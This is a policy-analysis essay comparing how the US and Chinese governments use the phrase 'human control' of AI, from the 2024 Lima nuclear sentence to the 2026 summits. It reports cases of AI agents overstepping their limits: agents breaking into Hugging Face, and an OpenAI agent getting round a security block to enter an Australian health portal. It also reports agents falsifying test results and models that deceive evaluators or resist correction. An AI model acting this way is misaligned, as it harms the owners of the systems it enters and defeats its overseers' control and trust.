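State regulation better describes how Beijing expects to achieve human control than what it means by the term. Xi's 2025 speech treats laws and state monitoring as the way to keep AI controllable, so a Chinese negotiator can sincerely mean technical control and still assume that regulators must be able to stop any service. An American negotiator might accept the aim but reject that assumption. Requiring companies to file models they use only internally would be the clearest sign that China's regulators were extending their control to the technical risks, but the 2023 measures still exempt those models.

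## What the two governments agreed in 2023 and 2024

The Chinese and American governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Chinese delegation included officials from the regulator that examines chatbots. The talks fell between Xi's summits with Joe Biden, then the American president, in California in November 2023 and in Lima, Peru, a year later. Of the three meetings, only the Lima summit produced a sentence containing the words "human control", and it was about nuclear weapons.

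### California, November 2023

Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. The Washington Times (2024) later reported that there had been rumours before the meeting that Biden would announce a ban on AI in various weapons, including nuclear warheads. Neither government reported such a deal, but both reported an agreement to hold talks on AI. They described its purpose differently.

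According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the leaders affirmed the need "to address the risks of advanced AI systems" and to improve AI safety through government talks. *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the talks among areas for dialogue and cooperation, next to a working group on illegal drugs, and does not mention AI risk or safety. It quotes Xi describing AI as an area of common interest, like climate change, and reports his complaint that American export controls were meant to contain China.

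The American reason for talking was closest to a concern about technical control, although the White House did not specify which risks it meant. Beijing presented AI as an area for cooperation and said American restrictions were making that cooperation harder.

### Geneva, 14 May 2024

American officials kept expectations low before the Geneva talks. Han (2024), in *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’*, reported that the two sides would discuss how each defined "risk" and "safety", and that nobody expected a joint statement. A senior official quoted in Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024) said the talks would emphasise advanced systems, but declined to comment on whether the two sides might pledge to keep AI out of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese agenda, reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting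 of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), was wider, covering technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern".

Each government published its own account afterwards. The American column below follows the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), and the Chinese column follows *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) from the state broadcaster CGTN.

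| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Approaches to AI safety and risk management; AI should be "safe, secure, and trustworthy" | Risks and measures to govern them; AI should be "beneficial, safe and fair" |
| Benefits | Sustainable development, for rich and poor countries alike | Social and economic development |
| International rules | Global consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | A global framework, with the United Nations as the main channel |
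| Complaint | Misuse of AI, including by China | American "restrictions and repression" in AI |
| Next step | Keep lines of communication open on risk and safety | Carry out what the presidents agreed in California |

The two accounts overlap on risks and benefits but differ most on who should write the rules and what the other side was doing wrong. The White House did not explain what it meant by misuse, but the official quoted by Radio Free Asia had said the delegation would raise the Chinese military's growing use of AI. Neither account includes the phrase "human control".

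Geopolitechs (2024), which translated a fuller Chinese readout, names officials from six Chinese bodies, including the internet regulator and the ministries for science and for industry. The Americans came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. Neither list includes a defence ministry, so apparently the people who write rules for opening fire did not attend, and the two sides were not equipped to discuss "human control" in that sense. Geopolitechs judged that the meeting had produced "very limited consensus" and no material outcome.

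### How the nuclear question moved

On 24 June 2024 Tarun Chhabra, a White House official who had led the American delegation in Geneva, gave the American position that autonomous systems should not be "getting near any decision to launch a nuclear weapon". In its report of his remarks, the Washington Times (2024) wrote that China had rejected such limits in Geneva, but it quoted him directly only on the American position and did not give China's reasons. At the same conference Kurt Campbell, the deputy secretary of state, said that China was reluctant to discuss its nuclear arsenal but might be willing to discuss AI.

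Washington wanted more than it later got. According to the same report, Washington hoped China would commit to keeping humans in the loop for actions related to nuclear command and control, which includes much that happens before a launch. It also wanted the two countries to exchange information on how they tested military AI.

China had called in 2021 for human control of weapon systems in general, but apparently had not applied the principle to nuclear launches in an agreement with Washington. In a question to Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, a reporter said China had also refused in the autumn of 2024 to sign a document from a meeting in Seoul that ruled out AI in nuclear launches (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024). Sullivan would not speculate about why Beijing had changed its mind. "We did not have this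 agreement at Woodside," he said. "We had this agreement today."

### The Lima sentence

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The Chinese text, by Han and Yang of Xinhua, reads 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定 (ying weichi you renlei kongzhi he wuqi shiyong de jueding). The controller is renlei (humankind), as in the general Chinese formula on AI.

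Out of context, the Chinese sentence can grammatically mean either that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons or that the two countries should uphold a decision that humans control the use of the weapons. The second reading is a little closer to Sun Chenghao's version, in which the weapons stay under human control. The official English translation, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), favours the first reading, because it uses the same thirteen words as the White House. Only the verb before those words differs, as the ministry's translation says the presidents "stressed" the need.

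The two governments published matching sentences in separate readouts rather than a joint statement. The match strongly suggests that officials had agreed on the wording in advance. Their other published statements on AI matched less closely at first.

| Point on AI | American readout | First Chinese readouts | Later Chinese overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address AI risks and improve AI safety | Yes | No | Yes |
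| International cooperation and AI "for good" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prudence in developing military AI | Yes | No | Yes |

The last column refers to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which a spokesperson issued about three and a half hours after the ministry's English readout. Beijing had endorsed the AI safety points but left them out of its main account, the one that a Chinese city government's website reposted. Anyone who compared only the two governments' first texts could therefore have concluded that Beijing had refused to endorse AI safety. The nuclear sentence contained the only specific commitment on AI that both governments included in those first texts.

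### Why the two sides could agree on it

The sentence on nuclear weapons covers only the decision to use them, and it leaves that decision to humans. A computer that chose by itself to launch a nuclear missile would clearly violate it. The general statement that AI must stay under human control provides no such test. The nuclear sentence also avoids the dispute over what counts as an autonomous weapon, which the United States and China define very differently.

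The agreement also did not require either government to reveal anything about its forces or admit to a dangerous practice. The verb "maintain" implies that humans already had control, and Sullivan said he saw no imminent risk of anyone giving AI control of nuclear weapons. He distinguished the agreement from arms control, which concerns the number and deployment of weapons. That distinction probably made the agreement easier to accept for China, which was unwilling to discuss its arsenal.

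A sceptic could object that a promise not to do something nobody planned to do is worth little. Sullivan's answer was that the larger danger lay in two nuclear powers with advanced AI being unable to agree on "basically anything" in these fields. He called the sentence a basic principle to build on but did not predict any further steps. By his own argument, much of its value depended on whether the two governments built on it.

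Press coverage was more favorable. *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (GZERO Media, 2024) called the agreement a big victory for Biden after months of reported Chinese resistance. *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (The Public's Radio, 2024) noted that China had never made the statement before. The GZERO headline overstates the agreement, since a country could use AI in much of its nuclear force and still leave the final decision to a person.

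### What it leaves out

Even for a decision to use nuclear weapons, it is unclear what counts as human control. The Soviet Union built Dead Hand, a system that could launch missiles automatically if the country's leaders were dead or incapacitated, and The Washington Times wrote that it reportedly remains in use. Its defenders could argue that humans control the decision because a human switches the system on, while critics would answer that nobody controls it at the moment of launch. The White House sentence does not mention AI, so it could apply to a simple automatic trigger. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) inserted "instead of AI", which suggests a narrower promise about AI alone.

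Other gaps are wider:

- Early warning. Software may tell a president that missiles are on their way. If it is wrong and he has ten minutes, he still makes the decision, but he makes it on false information, much like the officers who prepared to board the Chinese ship in 2026.
- Targeting advice. An AI system could recommend which cities or bases to strike and with how many weapons. A leader who accepted its first suggestion would satisfy the sentence.
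- Conventional weapons. The sentence does not cover them, although they can threaten nuclear forces. The Washington Times cited testimony to a congressional commission that AI could help track mobile missiles and submarines, and so expose weapons that a country had thought safe from attack. That could frighten its leaders into using them early.
- Verification. Neither side offered inspections or a description of its launch procedures, and neither defined "control". The exchange on testing that Washington had wanted is missing as well.
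- AI systems that act against instructions. A promise not to delegate a decision binds the people who might delegate it. Nobody had authorised OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face in 2026. An agent that broke into a military network and sent false orders would raise the same problem, and the sentence requires no safeguard against it.

American negotiators had sought a commitment covering nuclear command and control, which might have addressed part of the first two gaps. That commitment may have been harder to get partly because it was broader and would have required each government to consider how its warning systems work and what it was willing to tell the other.

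### Agreement on one decision only

In the Lima readouts, the two presidents accepted human control only for nuclear weapons. They asked that their countries develop other military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner", in the White House's words, but did not require human control of drones or missiles with conventional warheads. A broader commitment would have limited autonomous weapons, most of which both governments' positions permit.

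Technical control was also harder because developers do not yet know how to guarantee that an AI system is aligned, so a president cannot order it. He can order that no machine may launch a nuclear weapon, because his officers can carry out that order by keeping a person in the procedure. The Lima texts mention addressing AI risks and making AI safer, but they include no specific risk, test or duty for developers. Both governments could agree to this language while holding very different views of which AI systems were dangerous.

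The two sides did not seek agreement on regulatory control. Xi told Biden in Lima that democracy and human rights, and China's "path and system", were red lines that the United States must not challenge. Biden raised human rights in the same meeting. Chhabra had already listed AI-assisted surveillance by the Chinese state among American concerns. Using AI to control people is different from licensing a chatbot, but any discussion of what Chinese AI services may say would run into the same red lines, which the nuclear sentence avoided.

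### The sentence since January 2025

When reporters asked Sullivan whether Trump would keep the agreement, he said the incoming administration had given him no assurances. Trump took office two months later, and it is unclear whether his administration regards the sentence as its own policy.

The accounts published in 2026 differ. After the May summit in Beijing, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported an agreement to hold talks and did not mention nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) noted that Bessent spoke instead of a protocol to keep AI models away from non-state groups. In October, 卢 recalled in the Chinese state television report that the two countries' leaders had confirmed both the nuclear sentence and the clause on prudent military AI. This suggests that Beijing was content for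 the public to remember them, although the broadcast does not mean that the government reaffirmed them.

Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting in November seems to extend the Lima sentence beyond nuclear weapons. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". That would cover a nuclear strike and much more, but "involved" is a weaker word than "control", and the report doesn't mention Lima. The headline of Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) changed involvement to control, perhaps because the article set Bessent's remark beside Xi's general phrase about AI. Neither man's reported words contradict the Lima sentence, which both governments published, but the broader promise comes from one American official.

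## What each government reported from the 2026 summits

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. After each meeting, the two governments gave separate accounts of what the presidents had agreed about AI.

| Summit | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Bessent described a planned protocol to keep criminals and terrorists from exploiting powerful models | Xinhua reported an agreement to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI |
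| Washington, 23–25 September | The White House announced an "SI Dialogue", a channel for SI incidents and an agreement to call the technology "super intelligence" | Xinhua announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents; Xi said that the development of AI should always be under human control |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | Bessent said the next day that humans should always be involved in military decisions that SI makes | Xinhua reported Xi as saying that the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control |

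### Beijing in May

Neither account from May included a promise about human control. Bessent was talking about misuse, so the protocol was not about technical control. It comes closest to regulatory control, because somebody would have to decide who may use the strongest models. That is an inference, and a company could restrict access without a regulator's order.

Xinhua's announcement committed the two sides to talks but included none of the three meanings of "human control". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the presidents also chartered a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment in Beijing. The officials who handled trade also conducted the AI talks when they resumed in September.

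### The New York talks

Those officials settled much of the AI agenda before Xi reached Washington. Bessent told Axios, in a statement that the Chinese news site Guancha translated on 17 September, that he was willing to discuss how to avoid shared risks and keep the two countries' systems from splitting apart. He expected the talks to cover both closed models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. The distinction matters for technical control because a developer can't switch off copies of a model that other people have downloaded.

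Bessent then met He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, in New York. On 21 September, Phoenix Television reported, Bessent told CNBC that the two sides had already agreed to open a hotline for AI safety incidents. The incident channel that the White House announced four days later therefore did not originate in the presidents' talks.

China's Commerce Ministry described the talks on 24 September. Its spokesman, He Yadong, said the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The state broadcaster CCTV said He Lifeng and Bessent led the two sides. The dialogue was the first only within that mechanism, since Chinese and American officials had already discussed AI in Geneva in 2024.

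The Chinese delegation in Geneva had included the internet regulator and the science ministry. The Chinese accounts of the New York talks name only the two economic officials, though others may have attended. An unnamed American official told Axios that it made sense for Bessent to lead because he and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, were mainly responsible for policy on China. Neither Bessent nor He Lifeng commands troops, licenses chatbots or tests models, so other departments would have to carry out an agreement on any of the three meanings of human control.

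### Xi's sentence and Trump's position

During his visit, Xi said both countries had the ability and responsibility to develop and manage AI for good. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reported that he also said they should "ensure that the development of AI is always under human control".

In this sentence, people control the development of AI. This could mean that developers should build only systems they can correct and stop (technical control), or that people should decide how development proceeds, which in practice would require governments to regulate it (regulatory control). Both readings are inferences, though the word "manage" slightly favours the second. Nothing in the sentence suggests that it covers decisions about the use of force.

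Xi was probably not asking for a slowdown. That month, the Chinese foreign ministry had rejected calls from American AI companies to slow development and warned against "spreading panic", according to Guancha.

Before the talks, Trump posted that super intelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and added, "That is China's position also." If "it" meant the rules for AI, he was talking about regulatory control. He was right that both governments opposed the slowdown the companies wanted. But Xi asked the two governments to ensure something, and leaving AI where it was would have required nothing of either.

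According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, Trump told reporters after the talks that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence at length, but also that they had not spent much time on it. He added that "they" wanted to stop American progress because the United States was far ahead of China. In the newspaper's Arabic version, it is unclear whether "they" were the Chinese or the American executives who had called for a slowdown. If he meant the Chinese, he contradicted his own claim that China shared his position.

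The next day Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. In these remarks he did not use Xi's phrase or say what he thought human control should involve.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

The two governments' texts on the dialogue match closely. The White House said in its fact sheet that the dialogue would "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI". Xinhua reported in *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) that it would "exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits". Both governments also announced a communication channel for incidents, using "SI" in the American text and "AI-related" in the Chinese one.

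CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* reported that Beijing made no immediate comment on the American announcement. Xinhua published its own text the following day. The similarity between the two texts suggests that officials had agreed on an outline, as they had agreed on the Lima sentence about nuclear weapons in 2024. Xi and the White House also both spoke of "strategic stability" in the overall relationship, on the basis of respect, fairness and reciprocity.

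The two accounts differed slightly. The White House said that the two countries had "established" the dialogue and would hold the next exchange "by November 2026". Xinhua wrote that they had "agreed to establish" it and would hold the next round in November. Xinhua had already reported much the same agreement in May, about four months earlier.

Neither passage on the dialogue includes the words "human control", though Xi had used them during the same visit. The presidents agreed on a series of talks and a way to send warnings, while Xi made the promise about human control on China's behalf.

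An exchange on "risks and benefits" could cover any of the three meanings. The incident channel comes closest to technical control, because an AI incident would ordinarily involve a system doing something its operators did not want. Bessent's description supports this reading. He said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). But neither government has published a definition of an incident, and the word could also cover a cyberattack by criminals who used AI.

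EconoTimes pointed out on 17 November that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The channel is also limited by what each government knows. Even if it had existed in July 2026, Washington could hardly have warned Beijing about the Hugging Face break-in until OpenAI had traced the break-in to its own agents and told the government.

### The dispute over "super intelligence"

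The White House reported in its fact sheet that the two presidents had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Beijing did not report this agreement. The Korea Times reported that Trump had promoted the new name as "much more accurate" because he thought "artificial" made intelligence sound "fake".

Beijing replied politely but did not agree. Al Bayan quoted a Chinese spokesperson as saying that China attached importance to the American position on the name and respected the wording the United States had adopted. The spokesperson added that AI was still developing and that all parties could hold discussions and seek consensus, which implies that the presidents had not already agreed on the name.

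Chinese usage since then supports this reading. Xinhua's report of 26 September used "artificial intelligence" throughout. Three days later, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), a Xinhua report carried by Beijing Review, used "inter-governmental dialogue on AI", Chinese state media's name for the Geneva talks. Beijing thus presented the talks as a continuation of earlier ones, while Washington gave them a new name. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) also put the American term in quotation marks in its headline.

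The American government has partly changed its vocabulary from "AI" to "SI". The website menu on the page with the White House's September fact sheet listed "Lead the World in AI" as a priority. By November the menu read "Lead the World in SI", but it still linked to a site called AI.Gov.

To a technical reader, a promise to keep "super intelligence" under human control could sound like a pledge about the most extreme form of technical control. The Trump administration uses the term so broadly that the same promise would also cover ordinary chatbots. If China adopted the term, its officials would have to explain which sense they meant. This may be one reason Beijing kept to "AI", though its spokesperson did not say so.

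Translation can also hide the difference between the two governments' names for the technology. Reuters reported that Bessent, speaking about the dialogue on 10 November, called the technology "superintelligence" or "SI". The Russian state agency Sputnik's Chinese report of the same speech used rengong zhineng (人工智能), the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence.

### Bessent's speech of 10 November

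Bessent gave the speech in New York to the National Committee on US-China Relations, nine days before the presidents met in Shenzhen. According to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, he said the two countries would keep competing on AI but had to reduce its risks together. He said the dialogue should protect both countries from those risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

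According to the same report, he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". Evaluation and testing concern technical control, because developers test a model to find out whether it behaves as they intend.

The second part is ambiguous, but the most natural reading is that people should direct AI in general and be able to overrule it. This is mainly technical control, and human control over military AI would be one part of it. Bessent was talking about "this technology" as a whole, just after mentioning model testing, and did not refer to weapons in that sentence. The ambiguity arises because the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons uses the term "human judgment", and "command" is also a military word.

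The speech went further than the September texts, which had mentioned only risks, benefits and incidents. The remarks were prepared, so Bessent or his staff had presumably chosen the words with some care. But he did not claim that China had already agreed to exchange testing methods.

### Shenzhen on 19 November

Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting repeated Xi's general phrase with a few changes. In the version Global Times carried, Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The phrase now referred to AI itself, whereas in Washington he had spoken of controlling its development.

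The mention of safety risks suggests technical control, but Rediff's translation has "security risks" instead, which sounds more like a warning about hackers or foreign enemies. Neither translation mentions the armed forces.

China's foreign ministry gave the same general account and did not mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report on the meeting.

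The American side published Trump's own words first. On the day of the meeting, the White House posted *ICYMI: President Trump Talks China, Iran, Super Intelligence, and the Path Ahead* (2026), about a live interview he had given Fox News from Shenzhen. The post dated the interview to "last night". An evening broadcast in Washington would have aired on the morning of 19 November in Shenzhen, so Trump may have spoken before he met Xi, which makes the post poor evidence of what the two presidents agreed.

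Bessent gave the military version on CNBC on 20 November, after returning from Shenzhen. AsiaOne quoted three slightly different wordings: "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", and "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

All three concern human control over military AI, but they would permit different things. The table applies them literally to four cases. The first three are invented, and the fourth resembles what nearly happened with the Chinese ship in the spring of 2026. The answers are inferences from Bessent's words.

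| Case | Decisions that SI makes | Major military actions | Launch of a major operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drone selects a single lorry and destroys it without anyone's approval | Forbidden | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| Software starts a large missile attack without anyone's approval | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A general launches an offensive, and software then selects and strikes every target | Forbidden | Unclear | Allowed |
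| Officers board a ship because a chatbot has misread its cargo | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The third case depends on how often a human has to be involved. Centrum.cz asked whether approval of a whole operation would be enough or a commander would have to confirm each attack, a question the American administration had not answered. Udinmwen added that the governments still had to decide which actions counted as "major", and that neither had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

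In the last case the officers decide, so none of Bessent's wordings would forbid it. In his first wording, "SI makes" military decisions and humans need only be involved in them. Under the 2024 Lima sentence, by contrast, humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Bessent presented the agreement as separate from the rivalry over AI. In the same interview, he said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. That complaint was about misuse, a different problem from the one in the military agreement.

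### Whether Beijing confirmed the military version

No written statement released after the talks contained the agreement Bessent described, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. As of 4 December, China was not known to have confirmed or denied the agreement.

The trilateral declaration with Russia doesn't mention AI. Its point on nuclear war would have been a convenient place to raise the subject, since Washington and Beijing already had the Lima sentence to build on.

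Beijing's silence has at least three possible explanations. Xi may have agreed to the military point in conversation but not wanted it in writing. Bessent may have heard Xi's general sentence and applied it to the armed forces, which had just had a close call with the Chinese ship. Or the two sides may have discussed the principle and left the wording for later. The public evidence doesn't show which is right. China's handling of the Lima summit is a reason not to dismiss Bessent's account, because its first texts on that meeting omitted AI safety points that its foreign ministry confirmed a few hours later. But this time, two weeks had passed without such a confirmation.

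China has been willing to address military AI in a joint statement with the Netherlands. On 26 November Elbalad, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that the two countries' foreign ministers had issued the statement in Beijing, supporting stronger multilateral governance of military AI and a role for the United Nations. Supporting a UN process does not commit either country to keeping a person involved in any particular decision, which may have made the statement easier to sign.

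Beijing has also publicised military arrangements with Washington, revealing after Xi's September visit that the two armed forces were working on a memorandum on preventing accidents. Disagreements within the American administration have slowed progress on the memorandum, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

The two armed forces have other channels for discussing the matter. A crisis communications group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and a maritime working group met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, while the presidents were in Shenzhen. The Korea Times reported that the Shanghai talks focused on reducing unsafe encounters. Officers would eventually have to turn Bessent's military promise into procedures, but nothing in the public accounts of these meetings suggests that they have begun.

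### After Shenzhen

The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed the date and were preparing the meeting within the trade consultation mechanism. Their teams had discussed the agenda and the participant list in person and online.

Gilad Abiri argued in the Chinese business outlet Caixin on 24 November that, since the two countries had agreed to discuss AI's risks, they should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. His proposal combines technical control, which developers have to achieve, with regulatory control, since someone would have to make them comply. It also resembles the exchange on testing that Bessent had predicted two weeks earlier.

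By 4 December there was no public report that the meeting had taken place, and neither government appeared to have published an account of it. The officials may have met privately or postponed the session. By contrast, when Chinese and American officials held their first agricultural talks under the new Board of Trade on 23 and 24 November, China's Commerce Ministry described them as "candid, in-depth, and constructive" the next day, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026).

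Because the economic teams run the AI dialogue, a trade dispute can easily disrupt it. On 25 November, two days before the planned round, Washington announced plans for new tariffs, including a 20% tariff on China, according to Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*. China's Commerce Ministry asked the United States to return to dialogue. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. Whether the tariff plan affected the AI round is unknown.

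Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'* reported that on 1 December the ministry also attacked American restrictions on advanced chips and remote access to computing power. The ministry complained that the US Treasury had sanctioned Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets. Bessent, who heads the Treasury, was leading the talks on AI risk at the time.

That same day Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said the United States sought "strategic stability" with China and did not want to strangle the country. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

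## What a joint statement on human control would leave unsaid

Trump and Xi could use Xi's phrase in a joint statement when they meet in Miami in mid-December, though neither government had published such a text by 4 December. Both presidents could probably sign a sentence such as "AI must always remain under human control" without changing any policy, because each could keep using "human control" in the sense that suits him.

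Diplomats call such wording **constructive ambiguity**, a term often credited to Henry Kissinger. Negotiators use it when they agree on most of a text but are stuck on one point, and they choose a word that each side can read in its own way. Each government then explains the text at home in its own terms, and neither objects too loudly to the other's explanation. This works until an event forces someone to choose between the readings.

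Readers can rarely tell from a text whether its vagueness is deliberate. "Human control" was already vague in Chinese policy papers in 2021, so negotiators could keep the ambiguity by leaving the phrase unchanged. In the dispute over "super intelligence", the two governments use different names for the same thing, and China's foreign ministry says it respects the American choice. Anyone who compares the two texts can see that difference, but a disagreement over the meaning of "human control" would be much harder to see if both texts used the phrase.

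### Taiwan in 1972

Kissinger's best-known example is the Shanghai Communiqué, which the United States and China issued at the end of Nixon's visit in February 1972. The two countries had no diplomatic relations, and they disagreed about Taiwan, which Beijing claimed and Washington had promised by treaty to defend. Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, had rejected an early American draft that played down the disagreements. He wanted each side to state its own position, so parts of the communiqué give only one government's views.

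In the American part, the United States "acknowledges that all Chinese on either side of the Taiwan Strait maintain" that there is one China and that Taiwan belongs to it. The United States "does not challenge that position", but it does not say that it shares it. The rival government in Taipei also claimed at the time to represent all of China, so the sentence roughly described the position of both governments, though it ignored the people in Taiwan who wanted independence.

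In the English text of the 1972 communiqué, the United States "acknowledges" China's claim to Taiwan. Beijing has treated this as American acceptance that Taiwan is Chinese, while Washington maintains that it only took note of the claim. The Chinese text used renshi dao (认识到), to be aware of, which is close to the English. The 1979 communiqué establishing diplomatic relations again used "acknowledges" in English, but the Chinese verb was now chengren (承认), which usually means to recognise or admit. American officials told Congress that they regarded the English text as binding.

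The ambiguity gave both governments much of what they wanted. They opened liaison offices in 1973 and embassies in 1979. But a few months after the second communiqué took effect, Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act, which provides for the sale of defensive weapons to Taiwan. The two governments have argued about those sales ever since, though neither has renounced the communiqué.

Vagueness worked in this case partly because both governments knew exactly what they disagreed about. The vague sentence also stood next to a more concrete one, in which the United States set itself the ultimate objective of withdrawing all its forces from Taiwan. The last American troops left in 1979, so Beijing could watch Washington carry out one commitment while the question of Taiwan's status stayed open. The sentence on human control isn't paired with a concrete commitment, and the officials who agreed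 to it might not even know that they disagreed.

### Commercial hacking in 2015

Barack Obama and Xi were more precise in Washington in September 2015, when they agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets. The pledge applied only to theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The two governments published matching sentences in separate documents, as they later did in Lima.

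Washington understood the pledge to mean that governments could still hack each other for military and political secrets, but not to help their companies make money. The year before, American prosecutors had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking for commercial gain. Beijing denied that it stole commercial secrets and described China as a victim of hacking, so it could accept the pledge without admitting anything. The words "knowingly" and "intent" left further room for disagreement. If hackers stole a jet engine design for a state-owned firm that makes both airliners and fighters, the two governments could describe the theft differently.

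The pledge came with regular meetings of senior officials, a hotline and a promise to respond promptly to requests for help. In June 2016 FireEye, an American security company, reported a marked fall in successful intrusions by groups based in China. The fall had started in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, so the pledge can't explain all of it. By late 2018 a senior official at the US National Security Agency was saying China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. That December, American prosecutors charged two men with stealing data from technology companies and linked them to China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence service. Beijing called the accusations fabricated.

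The 2015 wording didn't end the dispute, but it let American officials make specific accusations against Beijing. They could describe an act, name the people they held responsible and cite the commitment the act violated. Nobody could do that with "AI must always remain under human control" unless both sides first agreed on what would count as a breach.

The 2015 pledge also shows how a precise text can miss the problem of misaligned AI. No government ordered OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face in July 2026 or knowingly supported them, so the break-in would not have violated a promise about what governments do.

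### Five cases

The table applies the sentence "AI must always remain under human control" to five cases. The first and third resemble real events, and the others are invented. The last column gives the defence a government could offer if accused of violating the sentence.

| Case | Technical control | Military human control | Regulatory control | Available defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent enters outside computer systems that nobody told it to enter | Failed | Does not apply, unless the systems are military | Kept, if the agent was not a public service | No weapon fired, and no public service broke its rules |
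| A warship's guns correctly shoot down a missile without anyone approving the shot | Kept | Disputed | Does not apply | The captain switched the guns to automatic |
| An officer approves a strike on the basis of intelligence that an AI system made up | Failed | Kept in form | Does not apply | A human took the decision |
| A chatbot obeys its user and writes a pamphlet that the law forbids | Kept for the user; the developer's filter failed | Does not apply | Failed | The model did what a human asked |
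| A registered chatbot passes its tests, then returns to its old behaviour after every correction | Failed | Does not apply | Kept on paper | The service has completed its filing |

In the first, third and fifth cases, the AI system does not act as people intended. In each case, a government could still truthfully say that AI had remained under human control, because another meaning of the phrase was satisfied or did not apply.

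**The intruding agent** is the hardest of the three cases to defend in public, since most people would say that an agent that has broken into somebody else's computers is not under control. It may take a long time for anyone to notice the intrusion, which weakens the defence a government could offer, that the developer stopped the agent in the end. According to the Chinese state television report on the two countries and AI, an OpenAI agent that was collecting Australian medical data in June 2026 met a security block, worked out a way around it and entered a portal of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It obtained internal files and tried to write to the server. OpenAI noticed only when it reviewed its records in August, so for about two months nobody could control the agent's conduct. OpenAI informed Australia by email on 10 September.

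An AI system can produce false intelligence in two ways. A chatbot may be wrong, as with the Chinese ship that American forces nearly boarded. An agent may also falsify a record to earn a better score, as some of OpenAI's agents did with their test results in July. Careful checking can catch both, but the second is more dangerous because an agent with a reason to deceive may produce exactly the evidence a checker expects. An officer's signature approving a strike looks the same in either case, and if the two governments adopted Bessent's version of the Shenzhen understanding, they could count the strike as compliant.

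**The chatbot that resists correction.** A model that behaved differently when it recognised a test could pass the regulator's checks and still be hard to correct. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express in *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* that China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 lists this kind of danger, including models that deceive evaluators and models that break out of test environments. Under the framework, developers should also validate safety during training. But the framework is guidance, and Zhao points out that it gives no independent evaluator an enforceable right to stay inside a laboratory during training. A chatbot could therefore hold a valid filing number despite having a fault that the framework describes.

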